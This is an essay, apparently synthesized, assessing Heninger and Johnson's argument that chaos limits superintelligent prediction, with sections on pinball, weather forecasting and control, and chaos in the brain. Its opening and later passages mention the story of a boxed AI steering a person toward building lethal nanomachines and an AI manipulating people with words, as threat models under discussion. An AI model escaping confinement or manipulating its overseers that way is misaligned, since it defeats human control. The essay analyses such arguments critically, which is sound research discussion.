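# Heninger's "AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos" and the limits of superintelligent prediction

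## The 2023 post and its worked example, a pinball table

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* is a wiki page about chaos theory and the risks of advanced AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop and its possible consequences, published the page on 31 March 2023, with Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson as its primary authors. They ask which arguments about AI risk assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine could predict almost anything. Their central claim is that some physical systems are chaotic, and that no forecaster, however intelligent, can predict such systems in detail for long. They offered the page as "a springboard for discussion, not a list of conclusions", and it is marked as under review.

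Heninger and Johnson start with a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. Someone keeps a powerful AI locked in a box and talks with it. The AI picks a remark that slightly changes the person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off a chain of events, too intricate for any human to follow, that ends with factories making lethal nanomachines. Heninger and Johnson call such a plan ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something no mind can forecast. They have only heard the story by word of mouth, and they grant that few people's worries rest on it. Most of the page addresses more important arguments.

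The page belongs to a series of one report, two wiki pages and three blog posts. The report, *Chaos and Intrinsic Unpredictability*, gives background on what chaos is, its varieties, other sources of unpredictability in principle, and how people have learned to cope. The other wiki page, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), looks for chaos in people at every scale from molecules to societies. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), a blog post from 7 April, introduces the series. Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), posted on 29 March, works through one numerical example, which can be used to discuss most of the dispute about the series.

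### What chaos rules out

Chaos is motion that follows fixed rules but in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The same starting state always leads to the same future, but nobody ever knows the starting state exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the standard formula, in which two states that begin a small distance d apart are roughly d × e^(λt) apart after a time t. Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small uncertainty grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Some authors instead quote the doubling time, which is about 0.7 times the Lyapunov time.

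Exponential growth of errors is not enough to make a system chaotic. If a rule multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step, errors grow exponentially, but the system isn't chaotic because the number just keeps growing without limit. A chaotic system folds as well as stretches, so trajectories that have separated are repeatedly brought back together. In a bounded system, the errors stop growing once the uncertainty is as wide as the system. A detailed forecast is then no more accurate than a guess from past averages.

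How long that takes depends on two things. One is the initial uncertainty, meaning the error in what the forecaster knows about the system at the start. The other is how much error the forecaster can put up with. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the forecast stays good enough for its purpose:

prediction horizon = Lyapunov time × ln(tolerable error / initial uncertainty)

What follows depends mostly on the logarithm, which Heninger and Johnson mention only in a footnote, where they point out that shrinking the initial uncertainty brings "only" logarithmic returns. Initial uncertainty has many sources: instruments have finite precision, theories have been confirmed only within some range, computers round numbers, models leave out outside forces, and at the smallest scales there are heat and quantum effects. A clever machine could reduce some of these but not all. This is their answer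 to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position and so saw the whole future. Even if such an intellect could predict the future exactly from exact knowledge of the present, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system gives roughly correct predictions only for a limited time.

The 2023 post defines a superintelligence as a mind with arbitrarily great cognitive ability and computing power that is still subject to physical law. The definition is deliberately generous, so that any limit on such a mind also applies to weaker ones.

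Heninger and Johnson say that statistical prediction, which means predicting how often outcomes occur without predicting which one will occur, is often still possible in chaotic systems. Someone who has no idea where one pinball will go may still know quite well what share of a thousand balls will leave by the left-hand gap. This works as long as the frequencies stay stable. In some systems the frequencies themselves drift chaotically, and in others the kind of long-run behaviour depends on how the system started. They think statistical prediction fails in both cases, apart from a few regularities that persist.

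Another way to get around the problem is coarse-graining, which means describing a system by averages or larger units and leaving out finer detail, as temperature and pressure do for the molecules of a gas. This works when the omitted detail averages away, but not when chaos keeps amplifying that detail until it affects the scale one cares about.

The aim is to estimate headroom, the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill physically possible. AI Impacts' wiki page compares three games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because nearly everyone learns as a child to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and machines have been better than the best human since 1997. Pinball is supposed to have little, because no mind could plan the next move once the ball has to bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

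Their conclusion names two arguments that chaos affects most. The first is the argument from headroom, that a superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly every skill that matters in a struggle for control. Skills that depend on detailed forecasts of a chaotic system have a low ceiling. The second concerns whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. Chaos would make this harder and perhaps impossible.

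The authors attach three reservations to the headroom argument. Many of the systems people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether, or when, they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant. It is also sometimes possible to control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. The authors therefore accept that fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic. These are large concessions, and the second and third reservations are close to the strongest objection to the pinball post.

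### Twelve bounces

Heninger simplifies the table to three round disks near the top. The disks have radius R and stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it hits a disk, so it moves at constant speed. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible, because it can't slip past the flippers while it is there. A real table has slopes, bumpers and friction, which make the ball harder to predict, so a limit on prediction for the simple table should also hold for a real one.

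Suppose the ball comes in along a line that misses the centre of a disk by a distance b. It strikes the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, and simple trigonometry gives b = R sin θ. Now add a second possible ball on a parallel line, displaced by a tiny amount db. It strikes at an angle that differs by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ. A bounce turns each ball through 2θ, so the two leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other. They then travel at least L before they reach the next disk, and by that time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Substituting for dθ:

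new error ≥ 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × old error

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, so N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N.

Suppose the initial uncertainty is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m. After eleven bounces it is only half a centimetre, but the twelfth brings it to 2.4 cm, about 244 million times its initial size. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if the ball would hit a disk dead centre on one of its two possible paths, it would miss the disk on the other.

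The factor of 5 is a minimum, and it doubles when the ball strikes 60 degrees off centre. Heninger also leaves out the error in direction that the ball carries from one bounce to the next. For a ball that runs straight back and forth between two of the disks, including this error raises the factor to about 6.9 and reduces the twelve bounces to ten.

Turned round, the result gives the number of bounces that a forecaster can see ahead:

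N = ln(tolerable error / initial uncertainty) / ln 5

| Initial uncertainty in the ball's position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometre (an atom) | 12.0 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metre | 22.0 |

Each bounce removes about 0.7 of a decimal digit from the forecaster's initial precision, so a thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by about 4.3 bounces. More thinking cannot recover the lost digits. The computation is easy, since anyone with a straightedge and compass could trace the path if the starting point were known exactly. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might beat people at forecasting past eight bounces if it designed better cameras or more precise boards. By the formula, predicting eight bounces requires knowing the ball's position to about 60 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of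 the width of a hair.

Heninger stops at the scale of an atom because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The more precisely a particle's position is fixed, the less definite its momentum becomes. He holds that preparing the ball's position more finely than an atom's width would make its velocity so uncertain that the forecast would still fail after a similar number of bounces.

Calculation does not support this. The principle requires the product of the two uncertainties to be at least 5 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a heavier object can have a smaller velocity uncertainty. For a pinball, which weighs about 80 grams, fixing the position to within an atom's width leaves a minimum velocity uncertainty of only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. At 1 metre per second the ball crosses the gap in a twentieth of a second, and over that time the extra error comes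 to 3 × 10⁻²⁵ m, which is negligible compared with an atom's width. The trade-off matters only when the position uncertainty is near 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller than an atom's width. This calculation, which Heninger does not make, moves the quantum limit from 12 bounces to about 22, or about 18 with the larger factor of 6.9.

His appendix on quantum pinball contains the same slip. He describes the ball as a wave packet, a wave concentrated in one small region, and explains that the packet's centre follows the classical path while its width grows at the classical rate. Eventually the packet covers the whole machine and only probabilities are left. This reasoning is sound, but the packet for an 80-gram ball can start out far narrower than an atom, so it takes about 20 bounces, not 12, to reach a width of centimetres.

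The slip barely affects his argument, because the limit depends on a logarithm, so a mistake by a factor of ten million changes it by only ten bounces. Physical details of the ball and disks may well limit the forecast before quantum mechanics does. Polished steel has bumps many atoms high, the disks give slightly under each blow, and the atoms in both surfaces jiggle with heat. A forecaster would have to know all of this about as precisely as the ball's position, so the practical limit could easily fall back to 12 bounces or fewer.

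### Predicting the ball and playing the game

The argument goes wrong when Heninger moves from the ball to the player. He introduces pinball to show that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence, but he derives a limit on forecasting a ball that nobody touches. In his simplified game the two limits are the same, because the launch is the player's only move. On a real table the player gets another move every time the ball comes down, so the two limits can differ.

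In *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern takes as an exercise the claim that nobody can reach an arbitrarily high score because bouncing balls are chaotic, and lists dozens of ways around it. Many are fraud, such as bribing the machine's owner to edit the score table. These have no bearing on the physics, though they show that an agent that wants a high score need not want to play pinball. Others do bear on the physics because they let the player push the ball after launch, using magnets outside the machine, jets of compressed air, or vibrators fixed to key spots on the table.

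A good player doesn't need any of that either. Heninger himself explains why some people are so much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it carefully up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They score mostly from the parts of the board where the motion is predictable and avoid the rest. In a footnote he calls the result "a pretty boring game" and guesses that designers release extra balls to put some chaos back. He takes this as support for his ceiling, but it reads more naturally as a counterexample, because a player who can keep the ball on the predictable part of the table can go on scoring, and the twelve-bounce result doesn't limit how long.

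Besides avoiding the chaotic region, one can stay in it and keep correcting the ball's path. Without corrections, keeping the ball on a planned path for N bounces requires an initial uncertainty smaller than 2.4 cm divided by 5 to the power N, which soon becomes unachievable. If someone can look at the ball after every bounce and push it back on course, the error grows for only one bounce before it is corrected. They then need to place the ball within about half a centimetre each time, however many bounces there are.

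This is control in the engineer's sense of keeping a system near a chosen course by repeated or continuous intervention. Heninger and Johnson do not dispute that it is possible in principle. On AI Impacts' wiki page they describe the weather as chaotic but still partly controllable, provided that whoever is steering it adjusts the inputs daily to keep up with the growing uncertainties. In general, the inputs have to act on the same quantities as the disturbances, strongly enough to cancel them, and they have to come faster than the Lyapunov time. Among the disks that time is about 0.03 seconds for a ball moving at 1 metre per second. A person takes around 0.2 seconds to react, which is too slow, but a fast camera wired to an electromagnet might be quick enough. Heninger and Johnson come close to this point on the wiki page when they allow that an AI could outplay a human by reacting faster,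 or by hitting the ball so as to avoid the most chaotic parts of the board, though neither advantage depends on long-range prediction.

Controlling an unstable system sometimes requires neither measuring nor predicting its motion. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest touch, but it stays up if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained why in 1951. The pivot's top speed must exceed the speed that a weight would gain by falling the length of the rod. For a 20-centimetre rod, this is about 2 metres per second, which a pivot moving 1 centimetre either way reaches at about 32 vibrations a second. If someone knocks the rod slightly to one side, the same shaking brings it back.

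Kapitza's single pendulum is unstable but not chaotic, so it doesn't by itself show that a chaotic system can be controlled. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of Heninger's kind, uses the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. A double pendulum can swing chaotically when left alone, but fast vibration can hold it upright too. The vibration only holds it in one position, which is far less than making it follow any path the operator chooses. The pendulum also falls if the motor stops, so this kind of control needs a continuing presence and a supply of power.

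The same reply contains a more general objection, that the argument from chaos proves too much. On that argument, chaos is common, plans need predictions, and chaos prevents prediction, so a superintelligence could not plan very far. The same reasoning applies to humans, yet people do make plans that work. A defender could answer that people have already found most of the regularity in the world and that what remains is chaos. That may be true, but a theorem about diverging trajectories does not establish how much regularity is left to find. The objection is a little unfair to this series, because Heninger and Johnson say outright that many tasks still have ample room for improvement, and they claim a low ceiling only for some. It does count against anyone who takes the pinball result as a reason to expect low ceilings in general.

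Heninger wrongly claims in his conclusion that a player who can't foresee the outcome can't devise a reliable strategy. The professional players in his previous paragraph are a counterexample, and so is a double pendulum that stays upright on a shaking pivot. His calculation still shows that once a ball is moving among the disks and nobody touches it, its path can be predicted for only about ten to twenty bounces, and that instruments a thousand times better add about four. That limit applies to any agent that gets one push and then has to wait, including the AI in the box with its single well-chosen remark.

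## The weather: how far ahead it can be predicted, and whether it can be steered

The weather is the textbook case of chaos in nature. On AI Impacts' wiki page, Heninger and Johnson treat it as a clear example of a limit on prediction. They say that predicting it more than 10 days ahead is impossible, and that historical averages eventually do better than a detailed simulation. They also think people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds.

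Heninger and Johnson are right that a single forecast eventually becomes less accurate than the seasonal average. Once a simulation has lost track of the real weather, it is no closer to it than a random day from the same season would be. The mean squared difference between two random days is twice that between a random day and the average, so the average has the smaller expected error. But they put the changeover at the Lyapunov time, which is too early. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) gives a doubling time of about a day for errors as large as those in today's forecasts. That makes the Lyapunov time a few days at most, yet five-day forecasts are clearly more accurate than the average. The changeover comes at the prediction horizon, which is several times longer than the Lyapunov time.

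### Why better measurements buy less and less time

The argument about superintelligence depends more on whether the forecast horizon is fixed than on whether it is 10 days or 14. In pinball it isn't fixed, because each tenfold gain in precision makes another 1.4 bounces predictable, until quantum mechanics sets a limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere does have a fixed horizon, because two nearly identical states of it become as different as two random ones within a finite time, "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

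Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains how small forecast errors grow. A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain small eddies. Errors in the large system double about every three days, those in a cloud double faster, and those in an eddy faster still. Because air motions of different sizes affect one another, an error in an eddy soon becomes an error in the cloud around it, and later in the whole system. This is what Lorenz had in mind in 1972 when he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

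Palmer illustrates the limit with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that observations are perfect and the model gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes brings smaller motions into the model, but errors in those motions grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement buys only half as much time, or 3.5 days. The next halving buys 1.75 days, and so on:

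7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

| Number of halvings | Horizon if errors grow twice as fast at each smaller size | Horizon if errors grow equally fast at every size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 14 days |
| 2 | 12.3 days | 21 days |
| 3 | 13.1 days | 28 days |
| 5 | 13.8 days | 42 days |
| Without end | 14 days | No limit |

The right-hand column corresponds to pinball. The factor of two is only an illustration. If each halving of the box size extends the forecast by a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one added, the limit is 7/(1 − r) days, which is finite whenever r is less than 1. The series doesn't go on forever, because air's viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. But it takes about 23 halvings to get from 10-kilometre boxes down to a millimetre, and by then another halving adds less than a tenth of a second.

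When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion have this property. The main evidence comes from physics-based weather models, which solve those equations approximately. Selz and Craig used one called ICON to run groups of forecasts from slightly different starting states, with differences ranging from the full size of today's initial uncertainty down to a thousandth of it. The first tenfold reduction extended the horizon steadily, as it would in pinball. After that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The figure depends on how much error one tolerates, and all the runs started from one date in June 2021.

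Other physics-based estimates are somewhat longer than 10 days. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model doubled every five days. They also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's initial uncertainty tenfold would allow skilful forecasts about 15 days ahead in the middle latitudes. In simulations with more detailed clouds, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. So 10 days is roughly how far ahead forecasters can predict now, and Heninger and Johnson were wrong to call anything beyond it impossible.

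How far ahead the weather can be predicted also depends on which feature is being forecast. Kieu (2024) points out in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* that the two-week figure traditionally refers to the broad pattern of air pressure about five kilometres up. The intensity of a mature tropical cyclone is predictable for only one to three days, and local rainfall for one or two.

Statistical prediction works further ahead than a single forecast and gives more information than the historical averages that Heninger and Johnson mention. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and count how many produce, say, a flood. Palmer describes aid agencies that send supplies in advance once the probability of a disaster passes a threshold. By averaging a group of forecasts like this, forecasters can retain some skill for up to about 23 days.

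### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit itself. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast is a neural network that takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later. Engineers trained it on decades of records from ERA5, a European reconstruction of past global weather.

They looked for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. They ran GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state and compared the result with what happened. They then calculated how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, and adjusted all the values to reduce it. After up to a hundred rounds of adjustment, they lengthened the forecast by three days and started adjusting again. They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020.

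At ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted states, so the typical error was about 63% smaller. The smallest reduction in squared error was 77%. For 61 of the dates, the search was extended to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard (a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal) for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill up to 33 days.

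A forecaster could not have made any of these forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim say they have shown that such starting states exist but have no way to identify them in real time. In a side experiment, they averaged the corrections over all 732 cases and added the average to every starting state, which reduced the error by only 1 to 2% over 30 days. Nearly all of the benefit came from corrections specific to the date, which they found using hindsight.

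Measuring the right starting state directly also looks hopeless. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, and at that rate an error grows about a billionfold in thirty days. Even rounding errors limited Vonich and Hakim's search. With numbers stored to about seven digits, it stopped improving the forecast beyond roughly 14 days, and they needed about sixteen digits to go further.

The result's implications for the real atmosphere are less clear. Vonich and Hakim reason that if the two-week limit held, no starting state should give a skilful forecast at 30 days. They therefore suspect that small-scale errors disturb the large-scale weather only weakly. But a correction to the starting state, chosen once the later weather is known, could also compensate for a later disturbance. If a thunderstorm on day five pushed a large weather system off course, the search might find a tiny change on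 day zero that produces the same shift in GraphCast, even if nothing in the real large-scale weather on day zero determined that shift. However, the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it has to match, which leaves little room to encode that weather directly.

To see how much of the correction was specific to GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim put the same corrected starting states into Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. At four days the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting snapshots that GraphCast uses and works on a finer grid. They still conclude that the corrections partly compensate for faults in GraphCast itself. The 21% is the better guide to how much the corrections improved the description of the real atmosphere.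 That gain is substantial, but it doesn't establish that weather can be predicted a month ahead.

### The missing butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be unsuited to measuring the limit. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones (as in the right-hand column of the table), which would mean that better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. Others showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared when Selz and Craig switched from a graphics processor to an ordinary processor. They trust conventional models more on this question, and cite Vonich and Hakim for the alternative view.

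Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to coarse-graining in the training data. ERA5 comes from a model with grid boxes about 31 kilometres wide, and AI models usually advance by 6 to 24 hours at a time, so training misses most of the small, fast motions. They tested this explanation on a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, training twelve networks of the same design on data of varying completeness. The networks trained on the coarsest data forecast the slow variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Training on complete data produced a butterfly-like effect, but made the forecasts about seven times worse.

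Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones but avoids the fast-growing errors of the small motions, so leaving out detail can improve a forecast.

The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, which has four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own, going from 24-hour to 1-hour steps cut the skilful lead time from 9.3 days to 2.0 and made tiny errors grow much faster. Some of that loss may simply come from the 1-hour network needing 24 times as many steps, each of which adds its own error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the 1-hour network shows the real butterfly effect, because its early errors don't reliably grow where it is raining, whereas those in physics-based models do. The network also produces more small-scale variation than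 ERA5 contains.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones in all four, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for the second finding is limited. In three of the models, the small-scale differences were already near their maximum at the start and had little room to grow. Only NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network, started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as expected. This test also used a single starting date.

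Clouds disturb storms in the real atmosphere even when a model leaves out this butterfly effect. The success of AI models at nine days shows that the effect can safely be left out for about that long, but it is little evidence of what happens after two weeks. Vonich and Hakim compared their forecasts with real weather, so the missing effect doesn't refute them, but it does make GraphCast's behaviour weak evidence about where the limit of prediction lies.

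### Steering a simulated cyclone

Someone who can keep correcting a system needs only short forecasts, and in this respect the weather is easier than pinball, because errors in a large storm take days to grow. The difficulty is finding a push that is both effective and feasible. Since 2022 researchers have studied this with control simulation experiments, which Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced. Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method*, describes a version that works as follows:

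1. Run a simulation that plays the part of the real atmosphere. The controller never sees its exact state.
2. Take measurements from it, add random errors, and combine them with a group of earlier forecasts to estimate the current state.
3. Run the group of forecasts forward from that estimate.
4. Treat the desired outcome as if it were a measurement from the future, and calculate a small change to the present state that would bring the forecasts closer to it.
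5. Add that change to the simulated atmosphere, update the forecasts and repeat.

Earlier studies of weather control usually compared one simulation with and without an intervention, which in effect gave the planner a perfect forecast. In this study, the planner has to cope with chaos. Sawada had already used the method to control a toy model with three variables. In a larger model with 40 variables, small, local and occasional pushes could reduce extreme values.

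*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) then applied it to a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast and removed water vapour from the lowest 500 metres of air. The aim was to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, since a higher central pressure means a weaker storm. The paper tested six versions, which removed vapour from smaller and smaller areas. Five weakened the storm and substantially reduced its strongest winds, but the most restricted one failed. Removing vapour worked best about 250 kilometres from the centre, where drier air weakened the thunderstorms that supply the cyclone with heat.

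The pushes were small for a cyclone but large in absolute terms. Each could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 for earlier proposals to cool the sea. But each removed about half a gram of water from every kilogram of air, which Sawada and colleagues equate with cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. Over 1,000 square kilometres, one push would remove roughly 300,000 tonnes of water. The target area also moves during the storm.

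The experiment also made control easier than it would be in practice. The controller had accurate hourly measurements throughout the storm, and its forecasts came from the same model that simulated the atmosphere, so they had no model error. Sawada and colleagues say they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable, and they leave the success rate over many storms to later work.

There are few real-world results on steering the weather. In Project STORMFURY, which began in 1962 and ran for about two decades, American researchers seeded hurricanes with silver iodide but did not establish that this weakened them. Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* that no study had succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world. They cut rainfall from a simulated storm cloud by about 10%, but did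 so by changing temperatures directly in the simulation. They describe finding practical ways to alter the real atmosphere as a major unsolved problem. Japan's Moonshot Program, a government research effort, is working on this problem.

There is probably a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, though it is further out than Heninger and Johnson say and hard to locate. Pangu-Weather already gives useful forecasts of large-scale patterns for 9.3 days. If the physics-based estimates are right, perfect instruments and unlimited computing would do little more than double that. Vonich and Hakim's 27.5 days would triple it, but would require finding the right starting states in advance. None of this sets a comparable limit on steering the weather. To weaken a cyclone by Sawada and colleagues' method, a superintelligence would need only one-hour forecasts and a way to dry hundreds of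 square kilometres of sea air on demand. The obstacle is equipment and energy, and chaos may reduce the amount needed because it lets a well-placed push grow.

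## The human brain: emulation and manipulation

To weaken a cyclone, a superintelligence would need heavy equipment. To influence a person it might need only words, which makes the brain the more important case for AI risk. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would stop anyone, however intelligent, from simulating a particular person well enough to foresee what that person will do. On AI Impacts' wiki page the argument has four steps:

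1. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically at every scale, from single neurons to the whole organ.
2. Any simulation has to coarse-grain the brain at some scale, leaving out finer detail.
3. If chaos amplifies small differences at every scale, the detail never averages away, and uncertainty about atoms grows until it affects behaviour.
4. Nobody can remove the uncertainty about atoms, so even the best physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second.

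Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, uses the term "scale separation" to mean that there is a scale at which finer detail averages out. Without such a scale, he wrote, the feasibility of emulation would be "much in doubt". Heninger and Johnson think some important part of the brain likely lacks one in some circumstances, though they don't claim that the whole brain does.

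### Chaos from the retina to the whole brain

Their evidence is in *Chaos in Humans*, in which AI Impacts highlights two experiments on sense organs. In one, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and of people. Below 9 flashes a second, every flash produced the same pattern of firing. Above 9, the cells could not finish responding before the next flash, and the pattern repeated only every second flash. Above 12 it repeated every fourth flash, and above 15 it became chaotic. Repeated doubling like this is a classic route to chaos. Yet people who watched the light said that it flickered, a report that is easy to predict even when the firing is chaotic.

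The other experiment studied the olfactory bulb of rabbits, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. It normally fires chaotically, but a smell the rabbit has learned can suppress the chaos, and the firing then settles into a regular rhythm particular to that smell.

Errors grow fastest in a small network from the guinea pig's inferior olive, a brainstem structure, where uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In human epileptic seizures it doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. AI Impacts calls seizures clearly chaotic, but later evidence suggests they are not. *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, a 2026 review, describes work by Toker and colleagues (2024) in which the waking brain operated near the border between order and chaos, while seizures locked it into repeating cycles.

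Nobody has settled whether normal brain activity is chaotic. It is hard to tell from scalp recordings because each electrode picks up millions of neurons, and some kinds of noise produce signals that look like chaos. *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* uses the 0–1 test, in which a point moves around a plane, taking one step for each value in the recording and turning by a fixed angle between steps. A regular signal keeps the point within a limited area, while a chaotic one makes it drift away. Pure noise also makes the point drift, so the test can't settle the question unless something else rules out noise. The distinction hardly matters for prediction, because noise spoils a detailed forecast just as chaos does.

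The one-second figure needs correcting because Heninger and Johnson again treat the Lyapunov time as the prediction horizon. If uncertainty starts at a millionth of its final size and doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, it reaches that size after 20 doublings, or 6 to 10 seconds. With the guinea pig's doubling time, the same forecast would last 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. These figures assume no new errors enter along the way, but in a brain they enter constantly.

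### How molecular noise reaches the network

The argument in *Chaos in Humans* is weakest at the smallest scale, where AI Impacts knows of no evidence that molecules in the human brain amplify quantum effects. But ordinary heat creates enough uncertainty without quantum effects. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike passes to the next neuron only if the synapse, the junction between them, releases a packet of chemicals, and often it doesn't. Between cortical neurons of one common type, the estimated chance of release in a living animal is about 10%. Release depends on so few molecules that their random motion does not average out.

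In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a small piece of rat cortex in detail, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that represented molecular noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the shared starting point made no detectable difference. They then switched off the noise and added one spike to one neuron. The runs with and without the extra spike still diverged, though more slowly, so the network was chaotic as well as noisy.

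Living cortex is also sensitive to single neurons. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger extra spikes in one neuron at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other recorded neurons fired more. The response grew roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of added spikes, so doubling the added spikes raised it by only about 23%. From the surrounding activity, a computer could identify which of up to ten neurons they had stimulated about 60% of the time, but this information faded soon after the stimulation ended. The experiment shows that a few spikes can have wide effects in a resting mouse's cortex, but not that they change its behavior.

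These results support Heninger and Johnson on the cortex at rest, but the cortex behaves differently when it receives input. When Nolte and colleagues fed their simulation signals recorded from rats during whisker movements, some neurons fired at the same times, to within milliseconds, in all 30 trials. In the layer that received most of the incoming fibres, those fibres made up only 7% of the connections onto neurons. Most neurons became much less reliable when they received the same input without feedback from the network, so the network itself spread the reliable response. The underlying voltages still diverged as quickly as before. The measured reliability is an upper limit, because the input was identical in every trial.

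Recordings from animals are consistent with this. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) found that touch responses in behaving mice often varied as little as is theoretically possible. Egas Santander, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*, found that densely interconnected groups of neurons made the firing of the whole network more repeatable in another detailed cortical model. In *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani (2026) found that feedback can also suppress chaos outright in a toy model with three variables.

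Chaotic spikes could also carry stable information. In the model described in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, many different spike patterns encode the same thing, so the network can lose track of individual spikes and keep the message. That would be a case of scale separation. But averaging over neurons works only if their fluctuations are mostly independent. For N neurons with a correlation of ρ between each pair,

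spread of the average / spread of one neuron = √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

With 10,000 independent neurons, the average fluctuates 1% as much as a single neuron. A correlation of 0.05 between neurons raises this to 22%, and adding more neurons barely reduces it. *Chaotic dynamics in spatially distributed neuronal networks generate population-wide shared variability* presents a model in which chaos produces such shared fluctuations. So the brain probably has scale separation for some signals, such as a touch on a whisker, and may lack it for others.

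### What an emulation has to match

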